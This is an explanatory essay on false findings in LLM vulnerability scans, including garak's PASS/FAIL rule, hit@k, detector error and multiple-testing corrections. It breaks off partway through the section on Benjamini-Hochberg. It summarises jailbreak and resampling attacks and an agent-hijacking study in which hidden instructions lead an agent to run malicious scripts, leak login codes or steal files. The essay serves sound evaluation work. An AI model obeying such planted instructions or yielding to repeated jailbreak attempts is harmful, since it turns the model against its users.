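# Multiple comparisons in LLM vulnerability scans: false findings across many probe and detector pairs, and how to report them

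## What a scan tests and how false findings add up

An LLM vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses in a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. It sends the model hundreds or thousands of prompts that try to make it misbehave, for example by leaking private data, writing malware, or dropping its safety rules in response to role-play (a "jailbreak"). There are too many responses to read by hand, so automatic classifiers sort them into failures and acceptable answers. The scan produces a table with one row per kind of attack, and the model usually looks vulnerable to some of them.

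A scan can run hundreds of tests on one model, each with some chance of a false alarm, so some probe and detector pairs would look bad even if nothing were wrong. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and geneticists and neuroscientists have dealt with it for decades. In LLM scans, the classifiers used as detectors also make mistakes, which accumulate separately.

### From prompt to PASS or FAIL

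The free scanner garak is a convenient example because its developers publicly document its scoring rules. Version 0.18.0, current in December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's page *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe is a set of prompts designed to make a model fail in one particular way. For example, one probe uses prompts that beg the model for a Windows 10 product key.

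When a scan starts, garak loads a "generator", which connects it to the model under test, and passes the probes to a "harness", the module that manages the run. By default, garak sends each prompt to the model five times, since an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. A detector, which is a rule or classifier, then decides whether each response shows the failure. An LLM that does this job is called a judge. The product-key probe has a detector named Win5x5, which, judging by its name, looks for five blocks of five characters, the format of a Windows key.

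The detector scores each response from 0 to 1, and an "evaluator" turns the scores into verdicts. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the default cut-off is 0.5. A response that scores at or above the cut-off is a hit, meaning that the detector marks it as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly. A made-up string in the right format would presumably count as a hit on the product-key probe, even if it unlocked nothing.

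Then garak prints one line for each pair, which is one probe scored by one detector. The line gives the number of acceptable responses, the total, and the word PASS or FAIL. A FAIL line also gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of scored responses that are hits. A pair fails if any attempt yields a hit, so a pair with one hit in 500 responses and a pair with 500 hits in 500 both read FAIL, though their printed ASRs differ.

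Several lines in a scan report can come from the same experiment, so counting lines can overstate the number of experiments. garak's *Reading the results* goes line by line through a small run from 2023, in which a single probe tried to get GPT-2, an old and small LLM, to produce profanity. The probe collected 20 responses, and several keyword detectors, each with its own list of offensive words, scored those same 20. The detector for insulting animal references found nothing, so its line read PASS with 20 of 20 acceptable. The detector for slurs about mental disability found three hits, so its line read FAIL with a failure rate of 15%.

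A full scan is much bigger. Unless the user narrows the choice, garak runs every active probe, which is somewhat fewer than the full list because some are inactive by default. It also uses only each probe's primary detector. Turning on the extended detectors makes the scan slower and more thorough, and adds more lines per probe. Each line can also cover many responses. Probes that set their own number of prompts aim for at most 256, or 1,280 responses at five per prompt, and NVIDIA's sample output includes a line based on 840 responses.

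*Augustus* (2026), a scanner from the security firm Praetorian, works on a similar scale. It has more than 210 probes and more than 90 detectors, and prints a table that gives each pair a score and a status of VULN or SAFE. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined garak and three other scanners (Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval) and found that all four match a set of attackers with evaluators. So the arithmetic below applies well beyond garak, though the any-hit rule may not.

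### Three claims people draw from one line

A line that reads FAIL can back up three quite different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim a scan can support is that a failure exists, meaning that the model can do a particular bad thing. One real example is enough to prove this. If the model has printed a working product key once, then it can print one, and the results of 199 other pairs don't change that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) often serves as this type of "existence proof", with no attempt at measurement. But the example has to be real, and a hit only means that the detector flagged the response, so somebody still has to read it.

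A rate claim is the stronger claim that the model fails in this way more often than some stated tolerance, say 2% of the time. It generalises from the collected responses to ones nobody has collected yet, so it can be wrong even if all 15 hits in a sample of 500 are genuine. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, make much the same distinction between failure cases and failure modes. A failure case is a single noteworthy example, while a failure mode is a pattern that predicts what the model will do with further inputs of the same type. A few anecdotes don't establish a failure mode.

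A rate claim also needs a tolerance and a statement of which prompts the rate covers, and garak's verdict supplies neither. The any-hit rule allows only a tolerance of zero. The rate could cover repeated runs of the probe's own prompts, or all the prompts that a certain kind of attacker might write. These rates can differ, since a model can have a low ASR on 100 jailbreak prompts from 2023 and a high ASR on newer ones.

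A comparison claim, such as "model A is worse than model B", has the strictest data requirements because it needs two rates that measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. The first method drew 392 responses to each prompt and submitted the most promising one, while the second drew only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the gap between the two ASRs is very little evidence of which method is better. Comparisons within one scan have a similar weakness. According to garak's *FAQ*, the results are not scientifically valid because scores from different probes share no common scale.

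The multiple comparisons problem also arises when an evaluation compares more than two models, prompts or agents, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out. Comparing every two of 20 models on a single probe takes 190 comparisons, about as many as there are probe and detector pairs in a large scan of one model.

The number of pairs matters a great deal for rate claims and comparison claims, but much less for existence claims, provided somebody checks the hits. I think much of the disagreement over whether scan results need statistical correction arises because the two sides have different claims in mind.

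### False findings across many pairs

A statistician tests a claim about a rate by assuming the opposite, that there is nothing to report, and trying to reject that assumption. The assumption is called the null hypothesis. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. For a pair in a scan, the null hypothesis might be that its true ASR, the rate one would see with unlimited responses, is no higher than 2%.

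The evidence against the null hypothesis comes as a p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a pair has 100 prompts with five responses each, 500 in all. At a true ASR of exactly 2%, one expects 10 hits. Chance alone will produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, and 16 or more about 4.7% of the time. A tester who works at the usual 0.05 level, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, would therefore let 15 hits go and flag the pair at 16. (These figures treat the 500 responses as independent. Five answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so real counts swing more widely.)

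Suppose a hypothetical scan tests 200 such pairs, each against the 2% tolerance at the 0.05 level, and the model is within tolerance on every pair, so every null hypothesis is true. If *a* is the error rate per test and *m* is the number of tests, the expected number of false findings is *m* × *a*, or 200 × 0.05 = 10. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for 60 tests and gets three.

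A single test produces no false finding with probability 1 − *a*. If the *m* tests are independent, the probability that none of them produces a false finding is (1 − *a*)^*m*, so the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*.

| Tests, each at the 0.05 level | Expected false findings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |
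| 200 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

The right-hand column is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false finding in a family of tests. A family is whatever set of tests one wants the error rate to cover. The expected number of false findings is correct however the tests depend on each other, but the FWER formula requires independent tests, and pairs that share responses, as in the GPT-2 run, aren't independent. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that without independence, the chance of at least one false finding can lie anywhere between *a* (all the tests err together) and *m* × *a* (no two ever err together), up to the limit of 1. When tests tend to err together, many scans have no false findings and a few have dozens.

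Ten false findings is also a worst case because it assumes that every harmless pair has a true ASR of 2%, right at the tolerance. The null hypothesis covers everything from 0 to 2%, and a pair well below 2% hardly ever reaches 16 hits by luck. At a true ASR of 1%, it happens less than once in ten thousand scans. A real model with many pairs near zero would produce fewer than ten false findings from sampling luck alone, perhaps far fewer. The number depends on how many pairs are close to 2%, which the tester doesn't know.

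Now suppose 20 of the 200 pairs truly exceed the tolerance and the test catches each with probability 0.6. (With 500 responses, this corresponds to a true ASR of about 3.3%.) The other 180 are still exactly at the tolerance. On average, the scan flags 20 × 0.6 = 12 real pairs and 180 × 0.05 = 9 harmless ones, so 9 of the 21 findings, or 43%, are false. It also misses 8 real problems, and a stricter test would miss more.

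Many people expect a test at the 0.05 level to be wrong about 5% of the time when it flags something. The 5% is a share of the harmless pairs. The reader of a scan report sees only flagged pairs, and what matters to that reader is the share of those that are false. Its average over repeated scans is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. Madras and colleagues write it as

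FDR = E[ false findings ÷ max(all findings, 1) ],

where E stands for the expected value and the 1 keeps a scan with no findings from dividing by zero. (Dividing the two averages, 9 by 21, gives a close approximation to this and not the exact figure.)

The FDR depends heavily on how many pairs have real problems. If 100 of the 200 pairs truly exceeded the tolerance, the same test would flag 60 real pairs and 5 harmless ones, so about 8% of findings would be false. If only two pairs did, it would flag about one real pair and ten harmless ones, so roughly 90% of findings would be false. A flagged pair is therefore less likely to be a real problem when the model is safer, which is a drawback when people use scans to check whether their safety work has succeeded.

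FWER and FDR are equal if the model has no real problems, because every finding is then false and the false share is either zero or one. Otherwise the FDR is the more forgiving measure, and the procedures that control the two rates differ accordingly. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* illustrates the choice with brain imaging, where one early data set required about sixteen thousand tests, one for each small block of brain. A researcher mapping active regions can tolerate one or two wrong blocks, and so has little need to guard against even a single error. Whether a security team is in the same position is disputed.

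The 43% comes from invented numbers, but there is some evidence that shares this high occur in practice. Madras and colleagues used LLM-driven methods to search for behaviour patterns in text and image models, such as conditions under which an image model draws cats of one colour too often. The methods reported a pattern when the searching LLM judged that it had found one, without any statistical test. The researchers then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95. These figures don't apply directly to scanners, which work through a fixed list rather than generating their own hypotheses, but they suggest that untested findings can be mostly false without anyone noticing.

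### False hits inside one pair

The PASS or FAIL verdict in garak does not test a pair against a 2% tolerance. The any-hit rule can produce false findings within a pair, even when a scan has only one pair.

Every detector has a false positive rate *q*, the share of harmless responses that it marks as hits. If all *n* responses in a pair are harmless and the detector's errors are independent, the scan still marks the pair FAIL with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is the FWER formula again, with responses in place of tests.

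| Responses in the pair | FAIL by error if *q* = 0.01% | FAIL by error if *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 1,280 | 12% | 99.8% |

With 500 responses per pair, even a detector that errs only once in 10,000 harmless responses makes a harmless pair FAIL 4.9% of the time, nearly the same rate as a conventional test at the 0.05 level. Over 200 harmless pairs, that produces about ten false FAILs. If the detector errs once in 200 responses, about 184 of the 200 harmless pairs would read FAIL, and the verdict column would carry almost no information. That 0.5% error rate is hardly pessimistic. Brokman and colleagues found that a 2024 version of garak had error rates as high as 37% in detecting successful attacks, although that number does not isolate false positives.

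This formula also assumes that false hits are independent. A keyword detector may wrongly flag a stock phrase that the model repeats in one probe and never uses in the others. The false hits are then concentrated in a few pairs, so fewer pairs fail than the formula predicts for the same average *q*. But the pairs that do fail will have a high ASR, which makes them look like the most serious findings in the scan.

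NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* advises users to raise the number of responses per prompt for statistical confidence. This is sound advice for the ASR, since a rate from 1,000 responses is steadier than one from 500. But under the any-hit rule, more responses also make a harmless pair more likely to read FAIL. Going from five responses per prompt to ten raises that chance from 4.9% to 9.5% with the very good detector, and from 92% to 99% with the other. More responses also make a FAIL more likely when the failures are genuine but very rare. In that case the effect may well be desirable, because a patient attacker can also try a thousand times.

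### Chance error and detector bias

There are two sorts of error at work, and they respond differently to more data.

Chance error comes from seeing only some of the responses a model could give, and it shrinks to almost nothing with enough responses. The GPT-2 run had three hits in 20 responses, an ASR of 15%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38% (the 95% confidence interval). If the run had produced 75 hits in 500 independent responses, the ASR would still be 15%, but the interval would be roughly 12% to 18%.

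Detector bias stays where it is. Chouldechova and colleagues set out how a judge's errors enter the measured rate:

expected ASR = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate),

where sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector marks as hits. The number of responses does not appear in the formula. Take a pair whose true rate is zero and a detector with a false positive rate of 3%. The expected ASR is 3%, above the 2% tolerance, and the pair is harmless. With 500 responses the test flags it in a little over four scans in ten. With 5,000 responses it flags the pair more than 99 times in 100. The extra data has made the tester nearly certain of something false. Bias can hide problems too. If the true rate is 4% and the detector catches only 40% of real failures, with no false positives, the expected ASR is 1.6% and the pair slips under the tolerance, more reliably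 so as the responses accumulate.

A p-value doesn't protect against detector errors, because it measures only how surprising the hits would be if the detector were right about each one. The same is true when comparing models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors are skewed in different directions for the two systems, so their expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46.

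The intervals that garak prints deal with part of this. For pairs with at least 30 responses, garak's *Reporting* describes 95% intervals around the ASR that account for sampling uncertainty. They also account for the detector's errors if its sensitivity and false positives have been measured. Otherwise, the calculation assumes a perfect detector. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, garak's developers have not evaluated every detector against labelled data, so a narrow interval on some lines means only that the detector gave consistent results.

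## The view that every hit should be reported without correction

A security tester may see much of that arithmetic as irrelevant, because a confirmed failure is real no matter how many other attacks the tester tried. If a role-play prompt gets a model to write working malware, anyone who finds the prompt can use it to get malware too.

An attacker can also keep retrying. According to garak's documentation, the model needs to fail only once, so a jailbreak that succeeds on one reply in five is a working jailbreak, even though an ASR of 20% makes it sound mild.

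*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports how much retrying helps an attacker. CAISI used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run an agent, which is an LLM that carries out tasks with tools such as email and file storage. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for its user, and tries to make it run a malicious script, for instance, or send a login code to a stranger. With one attempt each, five such attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. Retrying makes an occasional failure very likely to show up, but some attacks must have had almost no chance in at least some settings, because 25 attempts would be practically certain to succeed if every attack had a 57% chance each time.

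One of the five attacks steals a user's files and demands a ransom. Its success rate was low, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because a success would do so much damage. That is a good reason to keep rare hits in a report. The retry argument is weaker where attackers can be penalized for trying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, reports that harmful queries to proprietary models often led to account suspensions, though this risk doesn't apply to an attacker who has downloaded the model.

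Chouldechova and colleagues argue against careless comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt red teaming that reports single failures as an "existence proof." Such work can also turn up problems that nobody had thought to look for. The exemption ends when someone converts the hits into a percentage and compares it with another. A garak scan can be used either way, since it logs every attempt that a detector scored as successful and prints a table of rates.

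### Counting prompts instead of responses

garak has a measure built on the retry argument, called hit@k. For each prompt, it estimates the chance that at least one of *k* responses is a hit, and then it averages over prompts. The method follows the pass@k estimator that Chen and colleagues (2021) used for LLMs that write code. If a prompt has *n* scored responses and *c* of them are hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

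where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no hit at all.

The documentation gives an example with five prompts, in which hit@1 is 0.2 and hit@5 is 1.0. With five responses per prompt, those two figures are possible only if every prompt produced exactly one hit. The pooled ASR, which ignores prompts and counts responses, is 5 out of 25, or 20%. It would also be 20% if one prompt had produced all five hits, but hit@k would look very different:

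| *k* | One hit on each of five prompts | Five hits on one prompt, none on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the left-hand column, a patient attacker can use any of the five prompts. In the right-hand column, one prompt works every time and the other four have not worked yet. The pooled ASR does not show this difference, which matters to a tester who has to fix the model.

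By default, garak prints hit@1 and the value for the full number of responses, which is hit@5 in a standard scan. At full *k*, a prompt scores 1 if any of its responses was a hit and 0 otherwise. The 1.0 in the example therefore describes that run but poorly predicts the next one. If each response has a true 20% chance of being a hit, a new batch of five will contain at least one hit with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. All five prompts would succeed again only about 14% of the time.

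The value also depends on how many responses the tester chose to collect. A hit@5 from one scan and a hit@10 from another measure different things, and hit@10 will tend to be higher for the same model.

### Hits that nobody has read

False hits build up within a prompt, just as they do within a pair, because hit@k counts hits that no one has read. If the detector's errors are independent and its false positive rate is *f*, the chance of at least one false hit in *k* harmless responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *f* is 1% and each request gets 50 tries. About 39.5% of the requests then count as successful attacks, even though every response is harmless. With garak's default of five responses, the figure is 4.9%.

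But real failures add up in the same way. A model that fails once in 100 replies, scored by a perfect detector, gives the same hit@k at every *k* as a harmless model scored by a detector that wrongly flags one reply in 100. A steep rise from hit@1 to hit@5 could come from real failures or detector errors, and somebody has to read the responses to find out which.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows both effects together. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small LLM from Meta, without any jailbreak. In their main benchmark, with one response per request, all three of their automatic judges had scored Llama 2 at 0%. This time they drew 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, the software they used. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.) With a keyword matcher, which counts any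 response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the ASR was now 100%. It was 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences and 50% with an LLM judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the true figure at about 42%.

That manual figure is informal and has no written criteria behind it. If it is roughly right, the retry argument is correct about this model, which looked perfectly safe on one try but complied with about 21 of 50 requests when asked repeatedly. The keyword matcher still overstated the problem by more than a factor of two, partly because it accepted incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

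*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides more systematic evidence on unread hits. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, from five attack methods and four models. They rated 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its own counts give 22%.) The labelling standard was also fairly generous, since malicious code that would never run still counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply. The worst case was Best-of-N, an attack that keeps sampling slightly scrambled versions of a prompt, up to 10,000 times. A single flagged response from Best-of-N was very weak evidence that the model had really failed. Collecting several flagged responses for the same request raised the chance that at least one was genuine.

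A scan with five replies per prompt gives a detector far fewer chances to go wrong than that, so the share of false hits may be much lower, but the tester won't know until someone reads the responses. Once someone has confirmed that a response is a real failure, I think the case for reporting it without correction is about as strong as its supporters say, because the finding doesn't rely on a p-value that could be corrected.

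### How far resampling alone can go

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of a high ASR can come from asking repeatedly. They examined a published claim that certain decoding settings, such as temperature, make LLMs easier to jailbreak. For each of the 100 prompts in the MaliciousInstruct set, they drew 49 responses at each of 49 settings, then added two temperatures not in the original study, 1.5 and 2.0.

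For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR (the chance that a single response counts as a success) stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

These results are consistent because temperature changes how successes are spread over prompts. At a low temperature, the model answers a given prompt in much the same way each time, so the prompt tends to work nearly always or nearly never. At a higher temperature, many prompts that had almost no chance of success gain a small one, while others become less likely to succeed. If two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do, both measures are 0.2. If all ten instead succeed 20% of the time, the one-shot ASR is still 0.2, but almost every prompt will succeed at least once in 49 responses. The smaller Llama 2 7B Chat fit this pattern less well,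 and its one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. They sent the prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and drew 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. (Their main text names the 7B model, but their appendix names the 13B version for these prompts.) The share of prompts with at least one success was 0.83. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 0.88 on Llama 2 7B Chat, and most scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a hit from an elaborate jailbreak probe may be due more to the number of tries than to the jailbreak.

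The 83% figure does not show that Llama 2 gives in to 83% of harmful requests, because this part of the paper assumes a perfect judge for the sake of argument, and 50 tries per prompt leave a lot of room for false positives. Text generated at temperature 2.0 is often garbled, and the judge's creators found that it flagged responses containing only end-of-text or unknown-word markers, which they had to filter out.

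Many of the 160 prompts aren't very harmful either. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be fine for two. Confirming a hit therefore means reading the prompt as well as the response, since a model can comply fully with a harmless request.

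### The statistical case against correction

Epidemiologists argued against correction long before LLM scanners existed. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest version of the objection to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, starts from the fact that running more tests doesn't make any one of them less reliable. At the 0.05 level, a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being rejected "whether one or one billion are examined", so mistakes increase only because the number of tests does.

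Rothman describes correction as an insurance policy against false findings, but it increases the number of missed effects (type II errors). Rothman also rejects the premise of correction, that chance should be the default explanation for a finding. Rothman argues that nature follows regular laws and data are observations of nature, so researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

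Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, criticizes the simplest correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A level of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 with 20 tests and 0.00025 with the 200 pairs of the hypothetical scan above.

Correction can cause a scan to miss many real vulnerabilities. In that scan, each pair had 500 responses and a tolerance of 2%, and an uncorrected test flagged a pair at 16 hits. Bonferroni raises that threshold to 23. A pair with a true ASR of 3.3% reaches 16 hits about 60% of the time but reaches 23 only about 7% of the time. If 20 pairs have this ASR, the uncorrected scan will find 12 of them on average, and the corrected scan will find one or two. But correction also reduces the expected false findings from nine per scan to fewer than one in every 20 scans. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind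 of mistake does, but a security team that cares mainly about finding vulnerabilities would probably reject it.

Perneger's other main objection is that the verdict on one comparison depends on how many others the researcher made. Suppose a pair has 18 hits in 500, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. In a scan of three pairs, Bonferroni sets the level at 0.0167, so the pair counts as a finding. If the scan includes a fourth pair, on an unrelated attack, the level drops to 0.0125 and the first pair no longer counts, even though the model and its 500 responses are the same. Perneger compares this to a doctor who would have called a patient's blood count abnormal if the doctor hadn't also ordered a platelet count.

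A Bonferroni correction tests each hypothesis separately, so in a scan it would show which pairs passed the stricter threshold. It protects against false positives even when some of the null hypotheses are false. A weaker objection from Perneger is that the correction can tell researchers only that some difference exists somewhere, like a laboratory that reports "some" abnormal results out of 20 without saying which. Frane, in a reply to critics of correction, points out that this describes a single overall test rather than Bonferroni.

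Rothman's argument is also weaker in a scan. LLM responses are usually random draws, and the developers of a well-trained model have tried hard to bring every pair within tolerance, so "nothing to report" is a sensible starting assumption for many pairs. Even with a constant 5% error rate per test, a large share of the findings can be false, like the 9 out of 21 in the earlier example.

Statisticians still disagree about when to correct, and *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (2026) collects contradictory advice from the literature. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, allow that skipping formal correction may be defensible when an analysis has one focused research question. A tester who only wants to know whether a model leaks product keys may be in that position, unlike someone who runs every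 active probe to see what comes up.

Perneger also makes exceptions, and they sound much like vulnerability scans. Correction can make sense when a healthy person has several laboratory tests in a general check-up, or when researchers search for associations without hypotheses fixed in advance. It also suits repeated decisions, such as whether to ship each lot of light bulbs after testing a sample. A company that scans every new version of its chatbot and blocks the ones that fail makes this kind of decision.

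Even in these cases, Perneger prefers that researchers describe which tests they ran and why, without a formal correction. By that standard, a scan report needs more than a list of hits, because a reader who sees 12 flagged pairs also needs to know whether the tester ran 15 pairs or 200.

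## The view that error should be controlled across the whole scan

If a tester reports running 200 pairs and flagging 12, a careful reader can guess that some of the 12 are false but can't tell how many. People who favour formal correction think the reader shouldn't have to guess, because whoever publishes a list of flagged pairs vouches for the whole list and should know its error rate.

The main argument for controlling error across the whole scan is that reports select which results to emphasize. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, begin by observing that researchers emphasize their significant results, which greatly raises the share of false positives among the results people hear about. Similarly, a pair usually reaches the summary of a scan report because it had one of the lowest p-values out of 200, so the reader is relying on the selection as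 well as on the test. This is true even though, as Rothman rightly says, a test gets no less reliable when a tester runs 199 others.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gives a related reason. After a single test at the 0.05 level, a researcher can claim a discovery fairly safely, because the test would reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. A list of discoveries is equally safe only if the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis stays that small, however many of them are true. Holm also points out that accepting a null hypothesis isn't a discovery, because the test doesn't limit missed effects in the same way. A probe and detector pair left off a corrected list may therefore still reflect a real vulnerability.

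All this concerns rate claims and comparison claims, since a confirmed failure needs no p-value.

### A p-value for each pair

Most corrections take a list of p-values as their input, and a PASS or FAIL verdict doesn't supply one. For a single pair, the tester can use an exact binomial test. The tester sets a tolerance *t* before the scan, counts *h* hits in *n* responses, and works out how likely *h* or more hits would be if each response had probability *t* of being a hit:

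p = the sum, for *i* from *h* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *t*^*i* × (1 − *t*)^(*n* − *i*).

With 500 responses and a tolerance of 2%, the results are:

| Hits in 500 | ASR | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 3.2% | 0.047 |
| 18 | 3.6% | 0.013 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 0.0031 |
| 23 | 4.6% | 0.00025 |
| 25 | 5.0% | 0.00004 |

The calculation uses a true ASR of exactly 2%, but the result also holds for lower rates, because they make a high count even less likely. With a tolerance of zero, a single hit gives a p-value of 0, so the test is equivalent to garak's any-hit rule. Like the earlier figures, these p-values are calculated as if all 500 responses were independent, so the real ones are somewhat larger.

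Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts requires a different test, because a prompt that breaks one version will often break the other. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two versions got different verdicts. If the versions are equally vulnerable, each of these prompts is as likely to count against one version as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose each version answers the same 100 prompts once, and 12 prompts break only the new version while 3 break only the old one. Fifteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035.

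A variant called mid-p counts the observed split and its mirror image at half their probability, which lowers the p-value to 0.021. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends it for small sets of paired yes-or-no results. In simulations of such data at the 0.05 level, the ordinary test gave a false positive only 1.0% of the time, well below the 5% allowed, against 1.9% for mid-p. Mid-p also had more power, detecting a real difference 33% of the time against 28% for the ordinary test.

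### Guarding against even one false finding

Suppose a small scan has ten pairs with p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.014, 0.021, 0.034, 0.048, 0.19, 0.44 and 0.80. Uncorrected testing at the 0.05 level flags the first seven. The table shows the threshold each of four corrections sets for each p-value, with the flagged ones in bold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
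|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | **0.0050** | **0.0050** | **0.005** | **0.0017** |
| 2 | 0.003 | **0.0050** | **0.0056** | **0.010** | **0.0034** |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | **0.0063** | **0.015** | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | **0.020** | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | **0.025** | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
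| 8 | 0.19 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Pairs flagged | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

With ten tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 for each pair. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Ten tests at 0.005 add up to 0.05, so the FWER is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

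Bonferroni allows for any dependence between tests, but assuming independence would barely loosen its threshold. With 200 independent tests, the threshold that gives an FWER of exactly 5% is 0.000256, and Bonferroni's is 0.00025. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains that two independent rare events hardly ever happen together, so the sum of their probabilities is very close to the probability that at least one occurs. A correction can be much more lenient than Bonferroni only if false positives tend to occur together.

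Holm's procedure gains some power without any new assumption. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 10, the second with 0.05 ÷ 9, the third with 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, the third p-value, 0.006, is below 0.00625 and counts as a finding. The fourth, 0.014, is above 0.0071, so the procedure ends with three findings.

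Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each success, yet still keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. Suppose that four of the ten pairs are truly within tolerance. At most six other pairs can come before the first of these four, so when the procedure reaches it, the divisor is at least 4 and the threshold is at most 0.05 ÷ 4, or 0.0125. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of the four has a p-value that low is at most 4 × 0.0125, or 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of pairs within tolerance and any dependence between them.

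Holm's list always includes every pair on Bonferroni's list. In Holm's example of ten tests with six real effects, four of them very large, Bonferroni detected both smaller effects 44% of the time and Holm's method detected both 57% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better". They suggest that researchers may have neglected it because it was framed in terms of rejected hypotheses instead of p-values, and they offer a version that adjusts the p-values. In the ten-pair scan, the third-smallest p-value becomes 0.006 × 8 = 0.048, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05.

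### Limiting the false share of the list

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the FDR instead, which allows a few errors in a long list but hardly any in a short one. Their procedure also puts the *m* p-values in order, but it gives the p-value at rank *i* a threshold of (*i* ÷ *m*) × *q*, where *q* is the highest FDR that the tester will accept. It finds the last p-value in the order that meets its threshold, then flags that pair and every pair before it. With *q* at 0.05, the fifth p-value is the last to qualify (0.021 against a threshold of 0.025), so the list has five pairs. The procedure would flag the fourth pair even if its p-value were 0.0205, above its own threshold of 0.020, because the fifth would still qualify.

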